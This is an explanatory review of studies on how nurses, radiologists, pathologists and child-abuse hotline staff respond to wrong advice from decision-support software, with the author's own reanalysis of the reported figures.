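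Smith, Chua and colleagues (2026) note in *Automaticity and Habit in Recognition and Responses to Clinical Deterioration* that NEWS2, a widely used score that adds up points for abnormal vital signs, often flags patients who then come to no harm. This can lead to unnecessary escalation and overload the staff who respond. They also surveyed 220 nursing staff in Britain, Singapore and Finland about how automatic various habits were. Checking consciousness and recording vital signs were the most automatic, and asking the family how the patient seemed was among the least. This is unfortunate, because nurses need information that the score doesn't include, such as a relative's remark that the patient isn't himself today, to catch its mistakes.

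A trial tested a different early-warning tool, CONCERN, on real wards, where nurses could act. Columbia University Irving Medical Center's *Nurses and AI Collaborate to Save Lives* reports that patients monitored with it were roughly 25% more likely to be transferred to intensive care than those given usual care. They also had a 7.5% lower risk of sepsis, and their stays were more than half a day shorter on average, so many of the extra transfers were probably worthwhile. These overall results don't show what nurses did when the tool was wrong.

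### Trusting advice less and accepting it anyway

One hope is that nurses will notice when advice looks doubtful and treat it accordingly. Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses (2026) tested whether clinicians do both in *Clinicians' Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*. Their 59 registered nurses and 9 physicians each read 21 short invented cases with an AI diagnosis and recommendation, and the AI advice was deliberately wrong in 11 of them. For each case, participants accepted or rejected the recommendation and answered three questions about their trust in it on a seven-point scale. They then learned whether the AI had been right, and gained or lost ten points.

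Participants trusted the wrong recommendations less, by about 0.8 of a point after adjustment for other factors. They still accepted 374 of 748, exactly half. They rejected 112 of the 680 correct ones, or 16%. (One version of the task had a 45-second limit, and the researchers counted 50 unanswered cases as rejections. Without those, the figures are 52% and 13%.)

Signal detection puts this in the same terms as the intensive-care doctors' decisions to stop a dose. With a rejected wrong recommendation as a hit and a rejected correct one as a false alarm,

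d′ = z(50%) − z(16.5%) = 0 − (−0.975) ≈ 1.0

and c is about +0.5. The doctors had a d′ of about 1.5 and a c of about −0.2. So this mostly nursing group was less able to tell good advice from bad, and it leaned towards letting advice through where the doctors leaned towards stopping it. I wouldn't read that as a difference between professions. The doctors were looking at extreme doses in their own speciality, while registered nurses do not ordinarily make primary-care diagnoses at all.

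Nurses can trust a recommendation less and still accept it, because accepting is a yes-or-no choice. Someone whose trust drops from 5 to 4 may still trust the recommendation enough to say yes. The trust score also measures more than trust, because one of its three questions asked how likely the person was to act on the recommendation. All the questions were on one screen, with the decision first, so some people may have chosen a trust rating to match their decision. The analysis compares averages, so it does not show that individual nurses spotted an error and followed the advice anyway.

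Telling participants about the AI's mistakes did not obviously help. After four correct recommendations, 28 of the 68 participants (41%) accepted the first wrong one. The acceptance rate for the ten later wrong recommendations was 51%, although by then participants had repeatedly seen the AI marked wrong. The order of right and wrong advice was fixed, so the later errors may just have been more plausible.

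The bigger limitation is that the study had no group without advice, so some of the 374 acceptances may have come from people who would have reached the same wrong diagnosis alone. One physician set the reference answers, for cases that the researchers had drafted with GPT-4 and a 2010 textbook. Participants also could not escalate, because the task gave them no way to ask for a test or a colleague.

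*Why Nurses Intend to Override AI Alerts* sorted 239 nurses at a Romanian hospital into those who tended to over-trust AI (27%), those with balanced trust (41%) and those who resisted it (32%). Nurses worn out by alerts had the strongest intention to override them. But the questionnaire measured intentions, which may not predict much about how nurses respond to real alerts.

### A simulation of nurses' reliance

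Tajima (2026), in *Theoretical Exploration of Error Thresholds for Clinical AI Decision Support in Nursing*, tried to calculate how accurate software must be before nurses can safely use it. The model has two steps. Reliance is the probability that the nurse follows the software, and it depends on the software's accuracy A, the nurse's experience E (0 for a novice, 1 for ten years) and the complexity of the task C (0 to 1):

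reliance = 0.471 + 0.201A − 0.20E + 0.20C + 0.10AE + 0.10AC

error = reliance × (1 − A)

For a novice nurse on a complex task with software that is right 70% of the time, reliance is 0.88 and the error rate is 0.88 × 0.3, or 26%. The software would have to be right at least 89% of the time to bring the error rate below 10%. For a nurse with ten years' experience on a simple task, 81% accuracy would be enough.

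The evidence for the formula is weak. Tajima fitted the first two numbers to nine data points from experiments in which online workers predicted whether people at speed-dating events would want to meet again. Tajima assumed the four numbers for experience and complexity. Tajima calls the thresholds illustrative and says they should not be used to approve software for nursing.

The model also assumes that people are equally likely to follow the software whether it is right or wrong, but Choudhury's participants caught some of its errors. They accepted 66% of all recommendations, and 52% of the recommendations were wrong. The formula therefore predicts that they would accept wrong advice in about 35% of cases, but they did so in 26%. In Tajima's variant where clinicians catch more wrong advice, the accuracy needed to keep a novice's errors on complex tasks under 20% fell from 78% to as little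 as 52%.

In the basic version, a nurse who overrides the software is always correct, so software can only add errors. Tajima also relaxed this assumption. If experienced nurses on simple tasks are right 80% of the time on their own, even perfect software leaves an error rate of 8.6%, because they sometimes wrongly override it.

None of the model's versions distinguishes a missed escalation from an unnecessary one. On a ward where 5% of patients deteriorate, software that rated every patient as low risk would meet even the model's strictest requirement, an error rate under 5% for a novice on a complex task.

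## Radiologists and pathologists: the rating and the next step

The nurses in the Ohio State study rated their concern on a scale with no agreed point at which to call for help. Breast radiologists, by contrast, grade each mammogram (a breast X-ray) on the Breast Imaging Reporting and Data System, or BI-RADS, and each category comes with a recommended next step.

| Category | Meaning | Usual next step |
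|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing abnormal | Routine screening |
| 2 | Benign finding | Routine screening |
| 3 | Probably benign | Repeat imaging after a short interval, often six months |
| 4 | Suspicious | Biopsy |
| 5 | Highly suggestive of cancer | Biopsy |

Moving a woman from category 1 to 2, or from 4 to 5, doesn't change her next step, but moving her from 3 to 4 means a needle biopsy instead of a repeat scan. The percentage of categories that a radiologist gets right therefore doesn't show how many women would have had the wrong next step.

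Cîrlig, Olaru and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, treated category 4 as the threshold for action. Ten residents (doctors training in radiology) graded 223 breasts, then graded them again four weeks later while seeing a commercial AI program's output and their own first answers. They changed the category in 9.7% of 2,230 readings, raising it in 125 and lowering it in 91. Of the breasts that two experts had placed in category 4 or 5, the residents put 72.0% in those categories at first and 82.3% with AI. Nobody regraded the breasts without AI, so a second look may explain some of the gain, but the results show roughly how residents respond when the software is mostly right. Other researchers have deliberately given radiologists wrong advice.

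### Wrong categories on mammograms

The best-known result comes from *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023). In the study, 27 radiologists graded 50 mammograms using simulated suggestions that they believed came from a new AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

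According to the Radiological Society of North America's press release *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), radiologists at every experience level gave the right category about 80% of the time when the AI's suggestion was correct. When it was wrong, the 11 least experienced were right 19.8% of the time, the 11 with moderate experience 24.8%, and the five most experienced, who averaged more than 15 years in the job, 45.5%.

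These very large falls don't measure the harm done by the wrong suggestions, because every rating came with a suggestion and there were no independent judgements to compare with. The 60-point fall among the least experienced radiologists combines the benefit of correct suggestions with the harm of wrong ones. If those radiologists would have been right 60% of the time on their own (an invented figure), correct suggestions added 20 points and wrong ones took away 40. If they would have been right 45% of the time (also invented), the split is about 35 and 25. Each radiologist also saw each mammogram only once, so the correct and wrong suggestions were for different mammograms. Sánchez points out that 12 errors in 40 is a far higher rate than radiologists see from software in clinical use.

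The radiologists assigned categories but did not recommend next steps, so we can't tell how many missed or unnecessary biopsies the fall in accuracy would have caused. Some of the wrong categories would not have changed the woman's care. Dratsch and colleagues found that inexperienced readers were the most easily drawn towards categories that were too high, the kind of error that leads to unnecessary biopsies. On their measure of bias, the least experienced group scored 4.0, the middle group 2.4 and the most experienced 1.2.

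A later study did include unaided readings. *AI can mislead radiologists*, a trade-press report from AuntMinnieEurope, describes an experiment led by Filippo Pesapane in Milan. Six breast radiologists read 200 mammograms three times, at least a month apart. They read them first without AI, then with AI, and then with AI and a heatmap of the areas behind its suggestion. The researchers introduced plausible errors by shifting 30% of the AI's suggestions by one category.

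When the radiologists saw a shifted suggestion before deciding, they followed it in 65 of 180 cases (36%). When they decided before seeing the suggestion, they then gave up a correct answer for the wrong one in 61 of 180 (34%). Deciding first is a common recommendation for preventing automation bias, but it made little difference here.

Some of the 65 radiologists' answers would have matched the shifted suggestion even without the advice. Unaided readers were right 86.2% of the time on the mammograms with unaltered suggestions. If they did about as well on the altered ones, their total error rate there was about 14%, so the advice accounts for at least 22 of the 36 percentage points.

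With heatmaps, both rates fell by about half, to 17.8% and 17.2%, whereas explanations made no real difference in the London sepsis experiments. But the heatmap reading always came last, when the radiologists were seeing each mammogram for the third time, so familiarity may have helped.

### Scoring the category and the next step separately

Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues (2026), in *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, asked 20 radiology residents for both the rating and the next step in 15 written cases. Each case included a woman's history and a description of her imaging. ChatGPT-4 Turbo drafted the cases, and two breast radiologists edited them and agreed on the reference answers. Five cases were benign, five intermediate and five malignant.

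Each case came with an AI estimate of the risk of cancer and a short interpretation. The estimate was consistent with the reference answer half the time and otherwise fell in the wrong band, typically about 41 percentage points from the correct estimate. Every resident saw one version of each case. They gave a BI-RADS category and then chose between annual screening, short-term follow-up, additional imaging and biopsy. For scoring, the researchers grouped categories 1 with 2 and 4 with 5, so answering 5 instead of 4 did not count as an error.

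Residents chose the right next step 84.0% of the time with right estimates and 67.3% with wrong ones (p = 0.008). They chose the right category 72.7% and 62.0% of the time, respectively (p = 0.060). With wrong estimates, the whole group chose 25 fewer right next steps and 16 fewer right categories. The ten early-stage residents, who were in their first three years, accounted for 24 of the 25 and 14 of the 16.

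The table gives the early-stage residents' correct answers, out of 25 for each type of case.

| Type of case | Category, right estimate | Category, wrong estimate | Next step, right estimate | Next step, wrong estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benign | 15 | 12 | 19 | 12 |
| Intermediate | 17 | 13 | 16 | 10 |
| Malignant | 11 | 4 | 23 | 12 |

The malignant cases are the most worrying. With a wrong estimate, early-stage residents' rate of correct next steps fell from 92% to 48%. If the reference step for these cases was a biopsy, as it normally would be, missed escalations rose from 2 in 25 to 13 in 25. Some of those 13 may have been requests for more imaging, which would delay a biopsy without ruling it out. In the benign cases, the wrong estimates were too high and correct next steps fell from 19 to 12, presumably because residents ordered unnecessary follow-up or biopsies.

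Even when given correct estimates, early-stage residents chose the right next step for 23 malignant cases but the right category for only 11. So at least 12 times, a resident chose the right next step despite choosing the wrong category. This is inconsistent under BI-RADS rules, but a resident may rate a lump category 3, probably benign, and still ask for a biopsy, just as the doctor who ticked "unlikely" for sepsis still ordered the blood test.

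The size of the percentages may also be one reason the two answers differed. BI-RADS category 3 is for findings with at most a 2% chance of cancer, and anything above that normally leads to a biopsy. Dusunceli Atman and colleagues counted every estimate up to 32% as "low". A resident who read "30%" beside a malignant case could believe the figure, order the biopsy and be marked as having resisted wrong advice. Residents who knew the 2% rule would have been less likely to be misled by these low estimates. This may partly explain why the ten advanced residents chose the right next step for 22 of 25 malignant cases with right estimates and 24 of 25 with wrong ones.

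As in the mammogram experiment, nobody worked without AI, so the gap between 84.0% and 67.3% combines the help from right estimates with the harm from wrong ones. Early-stage residents graded only 44% of malignant cases correctly when given a right estimate, which the researchers acknowledge probably reflects a lack of skill as well as any effect of AI.

They also argue that residents keep their independence when grading a case but give it up when deciding what to do. As evidence, they report that, under wrong estimates, 19.4% of the residents who had the right category still chose the wrong next step, while the opposite mismatch occurred in only 4.3% of evaluations. The 4.3% figure is inconsistent with their own totals. Under wrong estimates, the residents gave 150 answers and got 93 categories and 101 next steps right. If 18 of the 93 (19.4%) came with a wrong next step, 75 answers were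 right on both counts. The other 26 right next steps must have come with a wrong category, which is 17% of all answers.

When residents got only one of the two right, it was therefore more often the next step than the category. This was already true with right estimates, when they got 17 more next steps right than categories. With wrong estimates, the difference fell to 8. The wrong estimates led residents to make fewer of the good decisions they had been making despite choosing the wrong category.

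### False alarms on brain scans

Kim, Schramm and colleagues (2025), in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, had nine radiologists look for aneurysms on 20 scans of the brain's arteries. An aneurysm is a bulge in an artery, and one in the brain can burst and kill. The radiologists read the scans once with the marks of a commercial AI program and once without, at least four weeks apart, which gave the unaided baseline that the study of breast-imaging residents lacked. On ten of the scans, the program had marked a normal vessel as an aneurysm. Two senior neuroradiologists set the reference answers.

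For each artery, the readers rated an aneurysm as certainly absent, likely absent, likely present or certainly present. They also recommended either no follow-up, another MRI scan, or digital subtraction angiography, an invasive test in which doctors pass a catheter into the arteries and inject dye. The table shows their answers on the program's false findings. Each group had three readers, so there are 30 answers in each condition.

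| Readers | "Certainly absent", without and with AI | MRI, without and with AI | Invasive test, without and with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced (residents) | 19 → 7 | 9 → 21 | 1 → 1 |
| Moderately experienced (radiologists) | 18 → 14 | 7 → 9 | 4 → 3 |
| Very experienced (neuroradiologists) | 19 → 19 | 8 → 6 | 3 → 3 |

Without AI, the inexperienced readers recommended some follow-up for 10 of the 30 false findings, about as often as the other two groups. With AI, they recommended it for 22. The false marks therefore added 12 unnecessary escalations, an increase of 40 percentage points, to the 10 that would have happened anyway.

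All the extra tests were MRI scans. When the residents half believed a mark, they seem to have chosen the cheaper and safer of the two tests, which takes time and worries the patient but doesn't require a catheter. Recording only whether readers escalated would miss that restraint.

The residents' recommendations closely tracked their ratings. Without AI, they chose "certainly absent" in 19 of 30 answers and recommended follow-up in 10. With AI, they chose "certainly absent" in 7 and recommended follow-up in 22. Both times, the number of follow-ups was one below the number of less-than-certain ratings. These are only totals, but they suggest that the residents ordered a test whenever they were less than certain. If so, moving from "certainly absent" to "likely absent" was enough to send a patient for a scan.

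Kim and colleagues' measure of accuracy could not capture that step because they counted both ratings as "no aneurysm", which is reasonable for judging whether the radiologist made the right diagnosis. Specificity, the share of patients without an aneurysm whom the readers correctly cleared, was 79% both with and without AI. But follow-up recommendations for false findings rose from 32 to 43 out of 90. A hospital that checked only the diagnoses would have concluded that false alarms did no harm.

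The software also helped the inexperienced readers find aneurysms. They found 69% without it and all of them with it. Three residents each read scans containing 12 aneurysms, so together they made about 11 extra detections and ordered 12 extra needless MRIs. Few hospitals would get as many extra detections per needless MRI, because aneurysms are much rarer in practice than in the study. Kim and colleagues assume that 2% of people have one and that software detects 91.2% of cases and wrongly flags 16.5% of healthy people. On those figures, 1,000 scans produce about 18 true alarms and 162 false ones. If readers reacted as the three residents did, they would order roughly 65 extra MRIs and find about six more aneurysms.

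That projection is based on three people in a study whose design encouraged them to use the marks. Before the participants started, the researchers showed them five sample cases in which the software was right and told them to look at its marks before the original images. Radiologists who look at the images first may be less influenced by the marks.

### Whether the rating or the next step moves more

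The two studies appear to disagree about whether wrong advice affects the rating or the next step. Among the breast-imaging residents, wrong estimates significantly affected the next step (p = 0.008), while the effect on the category fell just short of significance (p = 0.060). Across all nine readers of the brain scans, false marks significantly changed the ratings (p = 0.01) but not the follow-up recommendations (p = 0.21). This difference may not mean that wrong advice affects actions in one speciality and opinions in the other.

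The p-values don't support that conclusion. A p-value below 0.05 means the data would be unusual if the advice had no effect. A p-value above 0.05 means the data are compatible with no effect, but they may be just as compatible with a large one. To show that advice affects one decision more than another, researchers have to test the difference between the two effects.

The breast-imaging figures allow a rough version of that test. Right next steps fell by 16.7 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from 6.9 to 26.5. Right categories fell by 10.7 points, with an interval from −0.2 to 21.6. The intervals overlap for most of their length. Their widths imply standard errors of about 5.0 and 5.6 points, so if the two falls were independent, the standard error of the difference between them would be

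√(5.0² + 5.6²) ≈ 7.5

The difference is 6.0 points, less than its estimated standard error of 7.5. The same residents made both decisions, so the true standard error is probably smaller, but it would have to be about 3 for the difference to be significant.

The brain-scan result has a different explanation. Kim and colleagues used a test that relies on the answers that changed between the two readings. With four levels, the rating scale could register a reader becoming slightly less sure, but someone could lose considerable certainty and still recommend no follow-up. Two-thirds of the answers also came from moderately and very experienced readers, who hardly changed their recommendations. Among the inexperienced readers, the ratings and follow-up recommendations both changed significantly, each by 12 answers out of 30.

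The studies also made different comparisons. The one with residents compared wrong estimates with right ones, while the other compared false marks with no marks. In both studies, inexperienced readers who received wrong advice changed their ratings and their next steps, but neither study can show which changed more.

### Legal pressure to follow up

Two of the radiologists who read the brain scans told Kim and colleagues that they would feel compelled to follow up the software's findings for legal reasons, even when they doubted there was an aneurysm. Another said that a positive AI finding unsettles referring doctors, so a radiologist who disagrees with it has to justify the disagreement.

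Some of these comments came from the more experienced readers, whose recommendations hardly changed in the study. The very experienced group recommended follow-up for 11 of the 30 false findings without AI and 9 with it. But readers in an experiment can't be sued over their readings. In a clinic, the same neuroradiologists might dismiss the AI's mark and still order the scan, so the study may understate how much wrong AI advice would affect their patients.

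Their worry has some basis. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes an experiment in which more than 1,300 members of the public acted as jurors in invented malpractice cases. In one, a radiologist had missed a brain bleed. Just over 56% of participants sided with the patient when the case did not mention AI. The share was half when AI had also missed the bleed and nearly three-quarters when AI had found it.

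All of those cases involved real abnormalities. Dismissing a false mark harms nobody, but the radiologist can't be certain at the time that it is false. Following up every mark is legally safer, because a needless MRI is much less likely to lead to a lawsuit than a burst aneurysm. The penalty for disagreeing with AI therefore encourages even radiologists with sound judgement to escalate unnecessarily.

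When the radiologist and the AI had both missed the bleed, telling jurors how often the AI's all-clears were wrong reduced the share siding with the patient from half to a third. Penn State, whose researchers also worked on the project, reports that jurors were more lenient when they knew the error rates. For a radiologist accused of ignoring an AI mark, the useful figure would be how often the marks are false, which is about nine times in ten on Kim and colleagues' assumptions.

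No study has shown that these fears change what radiologists order. Sánchez considers it plausible but untested that AI increases defensive testing, and notes that doctors may face liability for following a wrong recommendation or for rejecting a right one. The most direct evidence is the comments from Kim's readers, in which two people describe what they expect they would do.

### How far experience protects

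The false marks on brain scans and the wrong estimates in the written breast cases had almost no effect on experienced readers. They did much worse in the mammogram experiments. The most experienced radiologists in Dratsch's study gave the wrong category more than half the time after a wrong suggestion. In Pesapane's study, the two most experienced readers followed 30.0% of the wrong suggestions that they saw first, and the two least experienced followed 41.7%, a difference of only 7 answers in 60.

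Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026), in *Automation bias in action*, tested experienced readers on a different kind of AI error. The ten readers worked in the NHS breast screening programme and had a median of 14 years' experience. They read 60 mammograms without AI, and again six weeks later with a commercial program that marked suspicious areas and scored them from 10 to 100. The set included 14 cancers the program had missed and 14 healthy women it had wrongly flagged.

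The readers marked areas for which they would recall the woman for more tests, so their answers were escalation decisions. The median reader caught 71% of the cancers that the program would miss when working unaided, but only 39% when using AI. These omission errors more than doubled the missed escalations on those cancers, from 29% to 61%.

Among healthy women whom the program had wrongly flagged, readers correctly cleared 21% without AI and 39% with it. In an example from AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, the program put three marks on a normal mammogram, with scores of 35, 35 and 10 out of 100. Six of the ten readers marked an area for recall without AI, but only two did with it. The low scores may have reassured readers who were already suspicious.

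Both results are consistent with readers becoming less likely to recall women in general. Calculated from the medians, the criterion c is about −0.7 without AI and 0 with it, a large shift away from escalating. The readers could not separate the two sets of mammograms well in either round (d′ is below zero both times). This is unsurprising, because the researchers had picked cases that the program got wrong. The calculation is rough because it combines medians from two small sets of mammograms. No group read the mammograms twice without AI, so part of the shift could have come from the second reading itself.

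Experience may protect better against false marks than against missing ones. A neuroradiologist can check a falsely marked spot and recognise a normal loop in the artery. When the software marks nothing, the reader has to search the whole image as carefully as they would without it. No study has tested this explanation by giving the same experienced readers both kinds of error alongside a second unaided reading. Kim and colleagues did not test missed aneurysms, although many of their readers trusted that the software had been tuned to catch everything.

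It is also unclear what "experience" means in these studies. Dusunceli Atman's advanced residents had more years of training, but they had also all completed a rotation in breast imaging, so their resistance may come from that specific teaching. The very experienced groups were also tiny, with five readers in the mammogram experiment, three in the brain-scan study and two in Milan.

### A percentage and a cut-off

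Pathologists often estimate what percentage of the cells on a slide are tumour cells. The laboratory uses the estimate to decide what it can do next, because a genetic test needs enough tumour DNA to work. Direct DNA sequencing requires at least 25% tumour cells. If a pathologist overestimates the percentage in a sample below that threshold, the test may miss a mutation and the patient may get the wrong treatment. If the pathologist underestimates the percentage in a usable sample, the laboratory may set the sample aside.

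In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 pathology experts, most with over 15 years' experience, to estimate the percentage on 20 images. Two weeks later, the experts repeated the task with an AI's estimates on screen. The estimates came from a working model that was very accurate on about half the images and often far off on the rest. In each round, the experts assessed half the images under a ten-second countdown.

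AI advice reduced the average error in the ratings from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points without the countdown and from 15.3 to 12.2 with it. The researchers then checked which side of the 25% threshold each estimate fell on. In 67 of the 560 aided assessments, the expert had crossed to the AI's side. Of these changes, 29 corrected a mistake and 38 replaced a right answer with a wrong one. The difference could easily be chance, but there is no sign here that following the AI across the threshold helped, even though the estimates became more accurate overall.

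The experts' average weight of advice was 0.51, meaning their estimates moved about halfway to the AI's. Rosbach and colleagues used a version of the measure that always falls between 0 and 1. It divides the distance the estimate moved by the sum of that distance and the distance still left to the AI's estimate. This version ignores direction, so if someone first says 20%, sees 40% and then says 10%, it gives 0.25, while the usual formula gives −0.5. It also counts ordinary variation between two estimates made two weeks apart as a response to the AI. A regression on the same data gave the AI's estimate a weight of 0.44, slightly below 0.51, and the expert's own estimate a weight of 0.55.

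The same weight of advice can change a decision in one case and not in another. Suppose a pathologist first estimates 20%, sees the AI's 40% and moves with a weight of 0.51:

20 + 0.51 × (40 − 20) = 30.2

The estimate has crossed 25%, so the sample now looks fit for sequencing. A colleague with a different slide first estimates 10% and sees 30%:

10 + 0.51 × (30 − 10) = 20.2

Both estimates moved by 10.2 points. If both first answers were correct, both pathologists are now wrong by the same amount, and average error doesn't distinguish them. But only the one who started at 20% has made a wrong decision about the test. The closer the first estimate is to the threshold, the smaller the AI error needed to change the decision. With a weight of 0.51, the pathologist who starts at 20% crosses the threshold whenever the AI's figure is above about 30%, while the one who starts at 10% crosses it only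 when the figure is above about 39%.

Time pressure raised the average weight of advice from 0.48 to 0.54. There were 19 wrong crossings both with and without the countdown, but the estimates in those cases missed the truth by an average of 27.8 points with it and 19.4 without it. More experienced experts relied on the AI less. The weight fell by about 0.06 with each step up a four-level experience scale, so it would be about 0.18 lower for experts with over 15 years of experience than for those with under five.

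Rosbach and colleagues report the 38 wrong crossings as an automation bias rate of 7%, or 38 out of 560. This rate describes how often the problem occurred in their experiment, but it understates the risk that wrong advice will sway a pathologist who was initially right, because the 560 include all assessments where the AI was on the correct side of the threshold or the expert was wrong to begin with.

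The paper doesn't give the number of assessments at risk, but it must be much smaller than 560. If the AI was on the wrong side for half the images, which is probably too many, at most 280 assessments were at risk and the rate was at least 14%. If it was on the wrong side for five of the 20 images and the experts were initially right about those 80% of the time, 112 assessments were at risk and the rate was 34%. Pesapane's 61 of 180 has the same problem to a lesser degree, because the 180 include cases where the radiologist's first answer was already wrong. If about 86% of the first answers were right, radiologists gave up a right answer nearer 39% of the time.

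The 7% also falls within the 6% to 11% that an earlier review found in other medical specialities, which Rosbach and colleagues take as a sign that automation bias is fairly constant across clinical settings. The agreement may mean little, because each rate depends on how often the software in that study was wrong.

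## Child-abuse hotline workers and miscalculated risk scores

Nearly everyone in the experiments described so far knew that no patient depended on their answers. Staff at the child-abuse hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, were deciding about real families when a software fault put wrong risk scores on their screens for about a year and a half. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) uses the county's records to study what the staff did.

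When somebody reports a worry about a child, hotline staff either screen the report in, which escalates the case by sending a social worker to investigate the family, or screen it out without an investigation. An unnecessary investigation can be traumatic for a family, and a missed one can leave a child in danger. The law requires the county to investigate some reports, such as those of bodily injury or sexual abuse, so the researchers studied only the reports on which staff had a choice.

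### The score and the supervisor rule

The county introduced the Allegheny Family Screening Tool in August 2016. It estimated risk from public records on everyone named in a report, including their earlier contact with child welfare, the criminal courts and mental health services. One model estimated the chance that a child would enter foster care within two years, and another estimated the chance that somebody would report the child again. The tool converted each estimate to a score from 1 to 20 and displayed only the highest score among the family's children.

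Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues (2022) observed and interviewed 13 of the hotline's staff for *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions*. A caseworker took the call, looked up the family's records, assessed the risk, recommended a decision, and then ran the tool. A supervisor, who could see the score, made the final decision. The caseworker's recommendation was independent of the score and would have made a good baseline, but both research teams analysed the final decisions instead.

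The tool labelled a report a "mandatory screen-in" if any child's foster-care score was 18 or more, but a supervisor could still screen it out by recording a reason. Caseworkers therefore needed a senior's approval not to escalate these reports, whereas a junior doctor usually has to ring a senior to escalate a case.

### How the researchers could tell which scores were wrong

Some scores were wrong because the database queries that fed the tool sometimes returned zero when the true value was not zero. A family with several earlier reports could therefore be entered as having none. The researchers compared the scores staff saw with the scores the model produced when rerun on correct data.

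Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova (2022) reanalysed the data in a second paper, also called *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*. They counted 10,946 reports from after the tool's introduction. The score on the screen was too low for 53% of them, correct for 22% and too high for 24%. Most of the errors were small, but 1,958 of the 2,849 reports that should have carried the mandatory label (69%) did not. Only 41 reports carried it wrongly. The fault therefore provides good evidence about omission errors but little about how staff respond when a report is wrongly labelled for investigation.

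### Before and after the tool

The table shows the share of reports that the hotline screened in before and after August 2016. "High-scoring" reports are those whose corrected score qualified them for the mandatory label, whether or not the label appeared.

| Reports | 2020 analysis | 2022 analysis |
|---|---|---|
| All | about 45% → about 45% | 63% → 57% |
| High-scoring | 58% → 71% | 65% → 77% |
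| All others | not given | 61% → 49% |

The two analyses differ on the overall rate, probably because the researchers prepared the data differently. In both, the staff investigated more of the high-scoring reports once they had the tool.

In the 2022 figures, the staff had previously screened in high-scoring reports only slightly more often than the rest. If high-scoring reports are counted as the ones that needed investigating, d′ (the ability to tell cases apart) rose from 0.1 to about 0.8, while the criterion c (the readiness to escalate) stayed near −0.3. So the hotline was about as willing to investigate as before but chose different families. Because this calculation treats the model's own score as the correct answer, d′ measures how closely the staff agreed with the tool, not how well they recognised children in danger. The change is an improvement only if the scores identified the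 right families.

### What the staff did with wrong scores

De-Arteaga and colleagues conclude that workers were more likely to override the tool when its score was badly wrong. Workers screened in about 30% of the reports with the lowest displayed scores, but very few of those whose corrected scores were that low. Among reports with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they screened in almost 60% of those that should have scored higher and about 30% of the others. They investigated reports with high corrected scores at about the same rate whatever score was displayed, even when the displayed foster-care score was more than 12 points too low.

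It is less clear that the staff corrected for scores that were too high. In most bands of displayed scores, they screened in overestimated reports about as often as correctly scored ones, and they did so less often only in the highest band. They investigated 66% of all reports that carried the mandatory label and 57% of those that carried it by mistake.

De-Arteaga and colleagues read the gap between 66% and 57% as a sign that staff were catching the false labels. But the 57% should be compared with how often staff would have investigated the same families without the label. The nearest figure is the rate for all reports, about 45%, which suggests that the labels led to some unnecessary investigations. With only 41 falsely labeled reports, the 57% has a margin of error of about 15 points either way, so it's compatible with both readings.

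### What the staff knew that the score left out

The hotline staff had to look at the evidence, whereas Skitka's students had a joystick task that drew their attention away from the gauges. The staff heard or read the allegation, which the score did not take into account. They could also open the county's data system, which still held the correct family history when the tool was reading zeros. Many had done the job before the tool existed and knew how to interpret the raw records. De-Arteaga and colleagues think this helped, and they wonder whether people hired later would do as well.

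Cheng and colleagues observed this kind of reasoning in 2021. In one case, a friend reported a single mother of four for drug use and neglect. The score was 11, which the caseworker considered low. But the report also mentioned serious dental problems, some of the children were young, and one had recently been truant, so the caseworker recommended an investigation. In another case the score was 20, the maximum, largely because the family had used mental health services more than 50 times. The child was already in custody, so the caseworker saw no point in investigating.

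In conversations reported in *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (Wildeman, 2026), caseworkers similarly disregarded mid-range scores and paid attention to very high or low ones. When they disagreed with a score, they said the algorithm relied too heavily on the past and lacked context. They were unlikely to change a decision to match the score. If that is typical, a wrong score of 9 instead of 12 probably does little harm, and the errors to worry about are those that push a family's score to either end of the scale.

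### Did the staff correct the scores, or were the families different?

The finding about displayed scores of 11 to 15 does not rule out that wrong scores misled workers. Suppose a worker gives equal weight to the displayed score and their own reading of the file. Two families both have a displayed score of 12, but one should have scored 18 and has a much thicker file. The worker will worry more about that family, but less than if the screen had shown 18, so they have only partly corrected the error. To measure how much the wrong scores misled workers, researchers have to compare families with the same corrected score, some of whom had the correct score displayed.

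Fogliato and colleagues made that comparison, adjusting for the month, the worker and the type of allegation. At the same corrected score, staff were more likely to screen in families whose displayed score was too low, the opposite of what a misleading score should produce. The odds were 1.7 times as high, enough to raise a 50% chance to 63%. A score that was too low can hardly have made staff more worried, so these families must have differed in ways that the corrected score missed.

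The fault could only affect families with something in their records, because replacing a value with zero changes nothing if the value was already zero. The researchers could also partly predict the errors from the other data, which would be impossible if the errors were random. They say the data can show that staff did not follow the score blindly, but not how many decisions the wrong scores changed. Neither the county nor the researchers have managed to reproduce the fault, so nobody can apply it to reports from before August 2016.

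The corrected score is also a weak reference answer, because it comes from the same model with better inputs and predicts foster care and further reports, which are only loosely connected to whether a child is being hurt. A better check is whether the investigator found enough to offer the family services or reopen an old case. Allegheny County Department of Human Services (2024) reports that investigators never see the score, so it cannot sway them directly. By this measure, the staff were right to worry about the underestimated families. Among investigated families, the odds of services or a reopened case were 2.8 times as high for an underestimated family as for one with the same corrected score and no error.

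This check covers only investigated families. The hotline screened out about 70% of the reports with the lowest displayed scores, and the study has no equivalent check on those children. The study therefore provides evidence that many escalations were justified, but it does not measure how often workers screened out reports they should have escalated.

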